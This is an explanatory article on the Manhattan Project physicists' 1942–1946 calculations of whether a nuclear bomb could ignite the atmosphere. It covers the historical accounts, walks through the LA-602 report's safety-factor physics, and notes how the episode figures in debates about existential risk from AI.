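# The Trinity atmospheric ignition calculations and their use in arguments about AI risk

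## What was the feared catastrophe, and why does it come up in arguments about AI?

Between 1942 and 1946, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, calculated whether such a bomb could ignite the Earth's atmosphere. In this feared catastrophe, called atmospheric ignition, the heat of the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air, the energy from that fusion would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction would spread around the world and kill everything on it. The physicists concluded that this could not happen, and the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, went ahead in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. The best-known statement of their reasoning is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called by its Los Alamos number, LA-602.

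The ignition question is a rare case in which a group of specialists noticed a way their own work might kill everyone, tried to settle the matter on paper, and then carried on. The episode often comes up in arguments about AI because some of the people now building advanced AI also say that their work could kill everyone.

### Fission, fusion and what keeps a reaction going

An atom has a tiny, dense nucleus made of protons, which carry positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Nuclei of medium weight, around that of iron, hold together most tightly, so energy is released when very heavy nuclei split (fission) and when very light ones merge (fusion). Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission in uranium in Berlin in 1938, and their exiled colleague Lise Meitner worked out what they had seen, according to Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might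 Blow Up the World*. Physicists already knew about fusion by 1942. The British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had argued in the 1920s that it powers the Sun, and Hans Bethe had worked out the Sun's main reactions in 1939.

Fission needs no heat, because a neutron has no charge and so a uranium nucleus doesn't repel it. When a neutron splits the nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction grows explosively. This requires enough uranium or plutonium in one place, called the critical mass. Air can't sustain a fission chain reaction, so the reaction stops when the bomb blows itself apart.

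Nazi leaders had a muddled version of the fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without stopping. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler disliked the idea of ruling over "a glowing star", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Americans were worried about the bomb's heat instead.

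Heat matters because fusion is hard to start. Two nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, and the nuclear force that could bind them acts only across a few femtometers (a femtometer is 10⁻¹⁵ meters). The energy it takes to push two nuclei to within a distance r of each other is roughly

E ≈ 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / r

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of protons in the two nuclei, r is in femtometers, and E comes out in MeV, or million electron-volts, the usual unit of energy for nuclei. Two hydrogen nuclei have one proton each, and the barrier between them is about half an MeV. Nitrogen has seven protons, so the product on top is 49 instead of 1. Two nitrogen nuclei touch when their centers are something like 8 femtometers apart, on the estimates of the 1940s, and the barrier comes to nearly 9 MeV.

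The only practical way to get a whole mass of nuclei moving that fast is to make it very hot, because temperature measures how energetically particles move. Nuclear physicists therefore often give temperatures in units of energy, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did throughout LA-602. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion kelvin.

The center of the Sun, at about 15 million kelvin, is 0.0013 MeV on that scale, hundreds of times too cool for the average pair of hydrogen nuclei to get over the barrier. Hydrogen still fuses there because a few nuclei move much faster than the rest, and because quantum mechanics occasionally lets a nucleus tunnel through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. Fusion therefore has no sharp minimum temperature, but its rate falls very steeply as the temperature drops. This is part of why a physicist in 1942 could not immediately dismiss the idea of burning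 air.

An atomic bomb is far hotter than anything people had made before. Its debris reaches several tens of millions of degrees, compared with about 5,000°C for an ordinary explosive, according to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*. That temperature is equivalent to a few thousandths of an MeV, which is hot enough to start fusion in the right fuel. Every hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion.

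Neutrons carry a fission reaction from one nucleus to the next, but a fusion fire spreads through heat, much as a burning log dries and lights the wood beside it. To keep the reaction going, each newly heated layer has to produce energy by fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons emit radiation, most of which passes through the surrounding air. The ignition temperature, if one exists, is the temperature at which production overtakes loss. If a bomb heated enough air past it, the reaction would have no natural place to stop. LA-602 attempts to show that air has no ignition temperature.

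Nitrogen was the main worry because it makes up nearly four-fifths of the air and its nuclei can release energy by fusing. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and then split into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 MeV. That is about twice the energy barrier created by their electrical repulsion, so in principle one reaction releases enough energy to drive another pair together. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set aside oxygen and argon because those nuclei are more stable.

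The second worry was that hydrogen in the sea would fuse. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, later described both fears to the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who made them public in a 1959 magazine article. Ordinary hydrogen, which the Sun burns, fuses extremely slowly. Bomb designers instead use its heavier forms, deuterium and tritium, whose nuclei contain one and two extra neutrons. In a later exchange recounted by Inside Science, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pointed out that ordinary hydrogen needs conditions like those inside the Sun. LA-602 does consider one effect of the sea. An explosion over the ocean would raise clouds of steam, adding hydrogen to the air, where it could react with nitrogen. The three physicists checked this and found that it added little to the danger.

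### People and dates

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, led the early discussions of bomb design and then directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Teller, a Hungarian émigré, raised the fear about the atmosphere. He also wanted a fusion bomb more than anyone else did, and the two ideas came from the same line of thought. Bethe, who had fled Germany, ran the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and by his own account never believed in the danger. Konopinski, a theorist, did much of the detailed calculating. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, a senior colleague who already had a Nobel Prize and ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who built the first nuclear reactor, had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite deuterium. On the eve of Trinity he offered to take bets on whether the air would catch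 fire.

The main dates are these:

- July 1942: Oppenheimer's group meets at Berkeley. Bethe, Teller and Konopinski are there, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), and Konopinski proposes tritium as a fusion fuel. Teller raises the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount. Oppenheimer travels to Michigan to tell Compton.
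- April 1943: Los Alamos holds its first conference. The agenda, which appears in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), has Teller speaking on the use of thermonuclear reactions, with Bethe, Konopinski and Fermi also on the program.
- July 16, 1945: the Trinity bomb explodes with the force of about 25,000 tons of TNT. The Theoretical Division had predicted 5,000 to 10,000. The atmosphere does not ignite.
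- 1946: Konopinski, Marvin and Teller write LA-602, which stays classified until 1973.
- 1952: the United States sets off fusion on purpose, in the first test of the hydrogen bomb's principle, at Eniwetok in the Pacific, according to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024).

Popular accounts often get two of these dates wrong. Ball, in Nautilus, writes that Oppenheimer travelled from Los Alamos to Michigan in July 1943. *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development Origins of Hydrogen Bomb* (1969), a history from the weapons laboratory Sandia, dates the trip to July 1942, with the news then spreading among scientists at Berkeley and Chicago. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since the meeting that prompted the trip took place that month.

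The other, more important error is about the date of LA-602. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) claims that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings, under that title, six months before Trinity. The report actually came nine to thirteen months after the test, and sources disagree only about the month. A seminar notice from the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, gives April 1946, while other listings give August, and a document-room stamp on the scanned copy is also from 1946. Perhaps the authors finished the report in April and a library received it in August. Calculations did exist before the test, and LA-602 summarizes that line of work, but it is a mistake to quote its abstract as the document Oppenheimer relied on.

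### A danger with no small version

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. If atmospheric ignition had been possible, it would have been as clear a case as any. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse, even a deadly one, but trial and error would not have worked for atmospheric ignition because no one would have survived to learn from the mistake.

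A small test could not have settled whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because whether a fire spreads depends on how big it is to begin with. In a small pocket of hot air, the fast particles escape into the surrounding cold air before they can react, so a small pocket that dies out does not prove that a larger one would. On May 7, 1945, the Trinity team rehearsed with about 100 tons of conventional explosive and learned, among other things, that they needed better roads and more telephone lines. A year earlier, the physicist Norman Ramsey had proposed testing the bomb itself on a reduced scale inside a sealed vessel, but Oppenheimer had insisted on an explosion comparable to the real thing. Neither the rehearsal nor Ramsey's small bomb could have revealed anything useful about the atmosphere. A test big enough to settle the question would have ignited the atmosphere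 if the fear was correct.

The remaining option is to measure the inputs separately and calculate the rest. The physicists could measure only some of them. Even in 1946 nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to assume a value and deliberately chose a high one.

Some advocates, who argue that advanced AI poses an existential risk, hold the physicists up as a model. The physicists saw a possible catastrophe, did the calculation before the test, and would have had grounds to stop if it had come out badly. These advocates want AI developers to do the same. Other advocates see recklessness in the story, because a few men working in wartime secrecy accepted some chance of ending the world without consulting anyone else. Skeptics, who doubt that AI poses such a risk, point out that some very able scientists feared a doomsday that the laws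 of physics ruled out, and they expect the fears about AI to prove unfounded too. People also disagree about whether a calculation like the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for nitrogen is possible for AI.

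## What did the scientists do about it between 1942 and the Trinity test?

The physicists almost certainly worked through the ignition question at least twice before the test. Bethe made a rough estimate in the summer of 1942, and Konopinski later went over the problem in detail at Los Alamos. Most of what else we know comes from participants who recalled these events between eleven and fifty-two years after Trinity. They disagree about how long the worry lasted and what they had feared would burn. Documents from the 1940s deserve more weight, but there are few of them. The one that would help most, a report from 1943, seems to survive only as a reference in other papers.

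### Berkeley, summer 1942

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), compiled for Los Alamos, is the nearest thing to an official account. David Hawkins, a philosopher, wrote the volume on the war years with access to the laboratory's records and many of its staff. He dated its preface August 6, 1946, four years after the Berkeley meeting.

Hawkins lists nine people at the meeting, including Oppenheimer, Bethe, Teller and Konopinski, and dates it to late June rather than July. They had come to plan the fission bomb. They estimated the damage it would do by scaling up from small explosions and by comparing it with disasters such as the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax. They also spent a considerable part of their time on Teller's proposal to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium. This was the future hydrogen bomb, which the physicists called the Super.

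The fear for the planet came from that proposal. According to Hawkins, Teller's first rough calculations left out radiation, which removes energy from hot material at a rate that rises quickly with temperature. Without that loss, a fission bomb appeared able to ignite deuterium, which made the Super look promising, but the reaction also appeared strong enough to burn the light elements in the Earth's crust.

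Hawkins adds that by that summer the physicists understood the energy losses well enough to say that a Super was possible in principle. He doesn't make clear whether Teller had put radiation back into his calculations before the meeting or his colleagues did it for him.

Bethe told the story differently. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him in 1991 and published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Bethe remembered "maybe eight physicists or so", which is close to Hawkins's nine. One day, he said, Teller came to the office and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb went off in it. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer got excited, called it a terrible possibility, and went to tell Compton. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each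 other, found it "incredibly unlikely", and said so. He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer was convinced once he got back from seeing Compton.

These two accounts give different reasons for dropping the fear. In Hawkins's version, Teller had overlooked how fast hot material loses energy, while in Bethe's, the nitrogen reaction hardly ever happens. Both can be true, since a reaction spreads only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it. But Bethe's reason is weaker because it depends on how rarely nitrogen nuclei get through their electrical barrier, which nobody had measured. An argument from energy loss could work even if nitrogen reacted as readily as theory allowed, and the later calculations used that argument.

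In an earlier interview, in 1982, Bethe said he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said, according to Nautilus. He added that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered to go to Michigan.

Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton, who met him at the station and drove him to a vacation house on Otsego Lake, as Wiescher and Langanke recount from Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Compton was a senior colleague with authority over the work, and Wiescher and Langanke also call him the leading expert on the scattering of light and on how very hot atmospheres cool. Teller's first calculations had neglected this cooling.

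It is less clear what the two men decided by the lake. Wiescher and Langanke, summarizing the memoir, write that the two thought further experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen. Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that they concluded they had to press ahead while trying to work out the risk, because German scientists might be building a bomb too. Yet Compton also told Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he believed that, he would have been prepared to stop. Ball notes that much of what Buck quoted repeats the memoir almost word for word. Even if the two men did agree on experiments, none on nitrogen followed during the war.

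Ball points out that Compton at first wrote as though Oppenheimer had come to announce the discovery of fusion, which physicists had known about for years. Compton remembered a fear about hydrogen in the sea as well as nitrogen in the air. Bethe spoke only of the air, and Hawkins, describing Teller's first calculations, mentions the Earth's crust. The likeliest explanation is that Teller began with a general question about light elements, which are abundant on Earth, that the group narrowed it to nitrogen after working out which reaction would be easiest to start, and that each man remembered the part that had struck him.

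According to Bethe, the question stayed open for only days, about as long as Oppenheimer took to cross most of the country and return. This account deserves some caution because Bethe gave it almost half a century later and got other details wrong. He placed Compton's interview with Buck in 1947 or 1948, more than a decade too early. He also blamed the interview for bringing the matter into the open literature, although he had published an article titled "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946. Because Bethe never took the idea seriously, he probably remembered it as a short episode.

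### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

Hawkins's main passage on ignition is in the part of the history that describes what the staff knew when Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. He writes that early in the project the physicists gave the possibility "the most careful attention". They considered light elements in the atmosphere and the crust, and found that the reaction between nitrogen nuclei in the air would be the easiest to start, if any could be started.

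They then made two assumptions that favored ignition: that nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other as often as theory allowed, and that they always reacted in the way that released the most energy. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At 3 MeV, or about 35 billion kelvin, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That was about 100 times the temperature at which they expected deuterium to start burning, and even further above any temperature a fission bomb would reach.

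In his official history, Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. He cited the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which physicists understood very well, and the general stability of matter in the universe. But he wrote that the "philosophic possibility of destroying the earth" remained, because matter can in theory turn into energy. He also admitted that scientists had almost no real knowledge of what makes stars explode, although most of them believed that the energy came from gravity.

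It is hard to tell how much of this passage describes work from 1943. Hawkins gives no source for the factor of 60, and he signed his preface in the same year that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote LA-602. He may have taken the figure from a wartime calculation, or from their report or a draft of it.

Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a paper in 1943 that might settle this. References to it give its number as LA-001, but even that may be a mistake, because it resembles LA-1, the number of the notes from the introductory lectures that the Berkeley physicist Robert Serber gave to new staff. A copy would show what the theorists had written down two years before the test.

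Bethe's memory fits the idea that a 1943 report came before LA-602. He told Horgan that at Los Alamos Teller had put "a very good calculator", meaning Konopinski, on the problem. He said Konopinski and a second person, whose name is inaudible on the recording, wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled the question. Bethe thought Teller, who had raised the alarm, also deserved credit for having someone check it properly after the others had stopped worrying.

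The work on the Super gave the theorists another reason for confidence. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they had thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite. By February 1944, when the laboratory's governing board reviewed the project, they were worried that deuterium would lose energy too fast to ignite. Hawkins writes that further calculations by Teller's group confirmed that ignition would be difficult. The solution was to mix in some tritium, as Konopinski had suggested at Berkeley. A small percentage would lower the ignition temperature from more than 200 million degrees to about 60 million.

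This matters for the air because deuterium nuclei repel each other far more weakly than nitrogen nuclei do. If an atomic bomb would have difficulty igniting a vessel of pure deuterium, which the designers had chosen because it burns so easily, it had very little chance of igniting nitrogen. This argument required no measurements of nitrogen. None of the participants' accounts gives it as the reason they stopped worrying, but the same few people were doing both calculations and almost certainly noticed the connection.

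Even so, the question kept coming back. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an article by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes a Manhattan Project scientist who seems to have considered the matter closed. He complained that the risk had "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often someone there would notice it, and the scientists would be asked about it again. The article doesn't name him, but he was probably Serber, a protégé of Oppenheimer's who was at the Berkeley meeting and whose lectures were published with his later commentary in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992).

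His complaint helps reconcile some of the disagreement. The theorists may have satisfied themselves in 1942 and still have had to deal with the question for years, because officials who couldn't follow the calculation kept finding mentions of it. Bethe described something similar when he told Horgan that the question "was not set to rest" in Compton's mind, because Compton had seen neither Bethe's estimate nor Konopinski's better work. The claim is striking because Oppenheimer had crossed the country to consult Compton, who had been dead for almost thirty years when Bethe made it.

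The most unsettling story about the calculation comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Los Alamos during the war and later became famous for his work on computing. He was the last of the witnesses to give his account. The article containing it grew out of a lunchtime talk in San Francisco in February 1997 and was published after his death (Davis, 1998, *Richard Hamming*).

As Hamming (1998) tells it, a physicist asked him to check some arithmetic. When Hamming asked what it was, the man replied, "It is the probability that the test bomb will ignite the whole atmosphere." Hamming decided to check it himself. When the physicist came back the next day, Hamming told him that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he didn't know about the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen nuclei capture one another, since there could be no experiments at the energies required. The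 physicist replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics, and left. Hamming was soon pacing the corridor, asking himself what he had done, because he was helping to risk all known life in the universe without understanding an essential part of the argument.

The story's central complaint is accurate, since nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction. But the story doesn't quite match the known calculations, which compare the rate at which hot air loses energy with the rate at which fusion supplies it. They produce a ratio, such as Hawkins's factor of 60, rather than a probability. LA-602 also sets oxygen aside, whereas Hamming remembered formulas for both gases. Perhaps the physicist was speaking loosely to a mathematician, or perhaps Hamming misremembered the details after fifty-two years. He may also have checked a calculation that has since disappeared. If his memory is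 broadly right, someone at Los Alamos was still working on the numbers, or at least having them rechecked, when people there were already talking about a "test bomb".

### The day of the test

Fermi's bets on the eve of the test are the best-known part of the story. In one version, the wager was on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. Bethe, who described the bets to Horgan, was sure that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and only wanted to relieve the tension. Bethe thought a few people may have taken the bet.

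That week or shortly before, the laboratory also had practical questions about the air. Hawkins writes that Fermi's division had estimated how much ozone and nitrogen oxide the explosion would create, because these gases are poisonous and would affect the light that the instruments were there to record. These concerns suggest that the scientists expected the atmosphere to survive the test.

James Conant, a chemist who advised the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, on technical matters, apparently wrote down his account of the test within a day or so. He had expected a quick, bright flash. Instead, white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, and his first thought was that something had gone wrong and the atmosphere really was burning. He described this idea as "once discussed as a possibility" and said people had joked about it only minutes before.

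Conant's words are better evidence than the later interviews because he did not have to reconstruct what people had thought. "Once discussed" means that by July 1945 he regarded the matter as closed, and the joke a few minutes earlier suggests that the people around him did too. But he had heard the conclusion without doing the calculation himself, and when the light lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

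Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain and that it "never occurred" to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. He worried instead about the initiator, the small device at the bomb's center that releases neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. He had worked on its design and feared that it would fail and make the test a fizzle.

Bethe, Fermi, Conant, Compton and Hamming more or less fit a pattern in which the people nearest the calculation were calm and those further away were nervous, but Teller does not. On October 31, 1945, three and a half months after the test, he wrote to Fermi to answer questions about the Super, including whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that there was not "the remotest possibility" of that, but he thought the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then had rested on "longer extrapolations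 from known facts".

Teller had a motive for putting it this way, because he wanted the Super built and it looked safer beside a bomb that had already gone off without igniting the atmosphere. But he was writing to Fermi, who had been there and would have noticed an invented doubt. Teller had also raised the question himself and put Konopinski to work on it. His letter is the earliest dated comment by any of the theorists on how sure they had been, and he sounds noticeably less certain in it than Bethe did in 1991.

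### What is established, and what is not

There is good evidence that Teller raised the question at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Bethe and Hawkins agree on this, and Compton's memoir confirms that Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan. There is also good evidence that the theorists had an answer before the test. Teller's letter refers to the conclusions they held at the time, and Hawkins, who wrote a year later, treats the analysis as part of the project's early work. Conant's "once discussed" shows that the people running the test could joke about the issue by the morning of July 16.

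We don't know how long they took to reach that point. Bethe's account implies days. If Konopinski and Teller did write a report in 1943, at least Teller still thought the question was worth working on then. If Hamming remembered correctly, someone was still checking figures shortly before the test. The best guess is that the theorists stopped being afraid within weeks and spent the next three years making the argument more careful, partly for their own satisfaction and partly because people outside the group kept asking about it.

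No one knows which calculation Oppenheimer and the others relied on when they went ahead. It may have been Bethe's 1942 estimate, which he never claimed was more than a quick look at the problem, or the missing report, or the pages that Hamming checked. They may also have relied on no single document and trusted Bethe, Teller and Konopinski, who by then all agreed. LA-602 came too late to be that calculation, but it is the fullest surviving version of the argument.

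## How does the LA-602 calculation work?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out to show that air has no ignition temperature. For each temperature, they compared the energy that air gains from fusion with the energy it loses to radiation.

LA-602 defines the safety factor as energy loss divided by energy gain, so the air cools whenever the factor is above 1. The factor is huge at the temperatures that bombs reach, but it falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or roughly 120 billion kelvin. Such a small margin would be alarming on its own, so the report also argues that no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and that a region large enough to keep burning would lose energy in another way as well.

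### Exaggerating the danger

Several of the numbers the calculation needed were unknown in 1946, so the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever their knowledge was doubtful. They aimed to set an upper limit on how fast nitrogen could burn, rather than estimate the actual rate, and then check whether even that limit was too slow to ignite the atmosphere.

They applied the policy at almost every step. They made the two assumptions Hawkins describes, about how often nitrogen nuclei react and how much energy each reaction releases. They also assumed that the fragments of each reaction give up all their energy where the reaction happens, so none of it leaves the hot region. They listed several effects that might reduce the amount of the bomb's energy available to heat the air, and ignored them.

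This method can only rule out ignition. If the exaggerated gain is still smaller than the loss, the real gain must be smaller too, and nobody needs to measure it. If the exaggerated gain had been larger, the physicists would have learned very little, because the excess might have come entirely from the exaggeration. The method also protects only against errors in numbers that they knew to be uncertain. Confidence in the loss estimate needed a different basis, because the dangerous error there would be to overestimate how fast hot air radiates. For this the physicists relied on the theory of how electrons and light interact, which they understood much better than reactions between nitrogen nuclei.

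### The reaction most to be feared

Two nitrogen-14 nuclei have 14 protons and 14 neutrons between them, and these can rearrange themselves in several ways. Present-day nuclear masses give the following energies for the main outcomes:

| Products | Energy released (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Silicon-28 and a gamma ray | 27.2 |
| Magnesium-24 and an alpha particle | 17.2 |
| Aluminum-27 and a proton | 15.6 |
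| Oxygen-16 and carbon-12 | 10.5 |
| Silicon-27 and a neutron | 10.0 |

The first reaction releases the most energy, but the three physicists dismissed it for two reasons. Two nuclei very rarely merge completely and release their energy as a gamma ray, a high-energy particle of light. When they do, the gamma ray carries most of the energy away through the air.

The remaining reaction of concern produced magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The physicists estimated that it released 17.7 MeV, half an MeV more than the modern value, and assumed that every nitrogen reaction released that much. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen-14 breaks up so easily that a collision should mostly rearrange the particles into one light fragment and one heavy one.

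They also checked whether other reactions could help ignite the atmosphere, such as those with hydrogen in steam from the sea. Only two reactions between a proton and a nitrogen nucleus release enough energy to matter, and one of them requires nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. A proton is also a smaller target than a second nitrogen nucleus, and the physicists expected protons to react with nitrogen at no more than half the rate they had already assumed for nitrogen with itself.

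The fragments of a first reaction might also hit fresh nitrogen before slowing down and cause more reactions. Experiments with neutrons and alpha particles fired at nitrogen had shown that, even at the most favorable energies, the chance of a reaction was roughly a sixteenth of what the physicists assumed for pairs of nitrogen nuclei. These secondary reactions could add something, but less than the amount by which the physicists had already exaggerated the main reaction.

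### How often nitrogen nuclei react

Physicists express the chance of a reaction as a cross section, the area of an imaginary target. If the incoming particle hits the target, the reaction happens. The unit is the barn, which is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters, or 100 square femtometers.

The physicists started with the 8 femtometers at which two nitrogen nuclei touch. One nucleus presents the other with a disk of that radius, and the disk's area is

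π × 8² ≈ 200 square femtometers = 2 barns

Using this value as the cross section assumes that every touch leads to a reaction. In their first version of the calculation, the physicists used 2 barns at every energy. This is much too high for slow nuclei, which repel each other long before they touch.

In the second version they kept the 2 barns only for pairs with enough energy to get over the electrical barrier of nearly 9 MeV. Below that, they multiplied it by the chance that the nuclei would tunnel through. The physicist George Gamow had worked out this chance in the 1920s, and physicists call it the Gamow factor. It depends on how wide the barrier is at a given energy, and for two nuclei that touch at a barrier height B it is approximately

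P = exp{ −(2/π) × √(E_G/E) × [arccos √x − √(x(1 − x))] }, with x = E/B

E is the energy with which the nuclei approach each other. E_G is a constant that depends on their charges and masses. It is about 16,500 MeV for two nitrogen nuclei but only about half an MeV for two ordinary hydrogen nuclei, which is the main reason hydrogen burns in the Sun and nitrogen does not.

Putting numbers into the formula shows how quickly the chance disappears:

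| Energy of the encounter (MeV) | Chance of getting through | Effective cross section (barns) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | about 1 in 90 | 0.02 |
| 4.4 | about 1 in 70,000 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | about 1 in 10³² | 10⁻³² |

At a given temperature, nuclei have a wide range of speeds, described by the Maxwell distribution. The fusion rate therefore depends on the average of σv over all pairs of nuclei, written ⟨σv⟩, where σ is the cross section and v is the speed at which the two nuclei approach each other. Gamow and Teller had used the same method in 1938 to calculate how fast stars burn, as Wiescher and Langanke explain.

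The energy that fusion supplies per nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two of them. With the constant 2 barns, this becomes

gain ≈ 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond

with the temperature T in MeV. At 10 MeV, each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV every microsecond on average. The version with the Gamow factor gives almost the same answer at very high temperatures, where most pairs that collide have enough energy to clear the barrier. At 1 MeV it gives a gain more than 200 times smaller, and below that the gain practically vanishes.

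### How hot air loses energy

At these temperatures, air is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. When an electron passes close to a nucleus, the nucleus pulls it off course and the electron emits a photon, a particle of light. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". According to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), it is also the main radiation loss in the plasmas that fusion researchers work with today, and it largely determines how hot, dense and large those plasmas must be to ignite.

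Nitrogen's high charge, which makes its nuclei hard to push together, also makes air lose energy to radiation much faster than hydrogen does. The radiation from each encounter between an electron and a nucleus grows with the square of the nuclear charge, which for nitrogen is 7² = 49. Each nitrogen nucleus also brings seven electrons with it instead of one. At the same temperature and number of nuclei per cubic centimeter, nitrogen therefore radiates about 7³, or 343, times as much as hydrogen.

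To find the loss, the physicists needed to know how hot the electrons were, and this was the most careful part of their calculation. Fusion gives its energy to the nuclei it produces. A moving particle shares energy most readily with particles of similar mass, so these nuclei heat the surrounding nitrogen nuclei quickly and the electrons slowly. An electron has about 1/25,000 the mass of a nitrogen nucleus, so very little energy passes between them when they collide. The electrons therefore stay much cooler than the nuclei.

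The electron temperature settles where the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it. Below that temperature, they take in energy faster than they radiate it and warm up, and above it they cool down. The physicists set the two rates equal and solved for the electron temperature at each nuclear temperature. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at a little under half an MeV.

Cooler electrons radiate less, so assuming they were as hot as the nuclei would have greatly overstated the energy lost to radiation and made air look much safer than it was.

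LA-602's use of separate temperatures for electrons and nuclei may also explain why its results differ from Hawkins's official history, which gives a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. If the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, they would radiate about 30 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus at 3 MeV, some 40 times what fusion could supply even with the constant cross-section of 2 barns. With cooler electrons, the ratio is only about 2. Hawkins's figure looks more like the result of a simpler calculation with a single temperature, in which case it probably came from an earlier stage of the work than LA-602.

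The physicists also assumed that the radiation escapes after the electrons emit it, since air this hot is nearly transparent to it. One possible objection is that a large enough mass of air would trap its own light and stay hot, as stars do. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Trinity's fireball briefly did this too, since it was opaque 16 milliseconds after the detonation and held its heat inside.

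Trapping the radiation would stop the reaction, because filling the region with light also takes energy. Trapped light reaches the same temperature as the matter around it, and the energy needed to fill a given space with light grows as the fourth power of the temperature. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimeter of air fused, released the full 17.7 MeV per pair of nuclei, and all that energy stayed there as light, the light would reach only about 0.0014 MeV, or 16 million kelvin. This is about as hot as the center of the Sun, and nitrogen nuclei hardly ever react at that temperature. Filling the same space with light at 1 MeV would take more than 100 billion times as much energy as the nitrogen could release.

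### The safety factor

LA-602 plots the rates against temperature in a graph. Wiescher and Langanke, who reproduce it, describe three curves: the gain with a constant cross section, the gain with the Gamow factor, and the loss to radiation. The loss curve lies above both gain curves at every temperature shown.

The table below is a rough recalculation with modern formulas for the radiation and for the exchange of energy between nuclei and electrons. The rates are in MeV per microsecond for each nitrogen nucleus.

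| Temperature of nuclei (MeV) | Temperature of electrons (MeV) | Loss | Gain, constant 2 barns | Safety factor, constant 2 barns | Safety factor, with Gamow factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.42 | about 2 | several hundred |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.73 | about 2 | about 7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 | about 2 | about 2.5 |

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a loss near 10 MeV about a fifth lower than the one in the table, so their safety factor was 1.6 instead of 2. That is close agreement for a 1946 calculation.

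With the constant cross section, the safety factor hardly changes with temperature, because gain and loss rise together. This version is very unrealistic at low temperatures, but even so, air fails to ignite. With the Gamow factor, the safety factor is enormous at low temperatures and falls steeply as more nuclei get past the barrier. At 0.1 MeV, which is about a billion kelvin and far hotter than the debris of an atomic bomb, the safety factor is something like 10²⁰. By 10 MeV the barrier has little effect, so the two versions nearly agree and the safety factor is close to its minimum.

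At that minimum, the air loses about 2.1 MeV per nucleus to radiation every microsecond and gains about 1.3 MeV from fusion. The hot air holds about 23 MeV per nucleus, including the energy of its electrons. Without fusion, radiation would remove that energy in roughly ten microseconds. With fusion at the exaggerated rate, the air would still cool, but it would take about three times as long.

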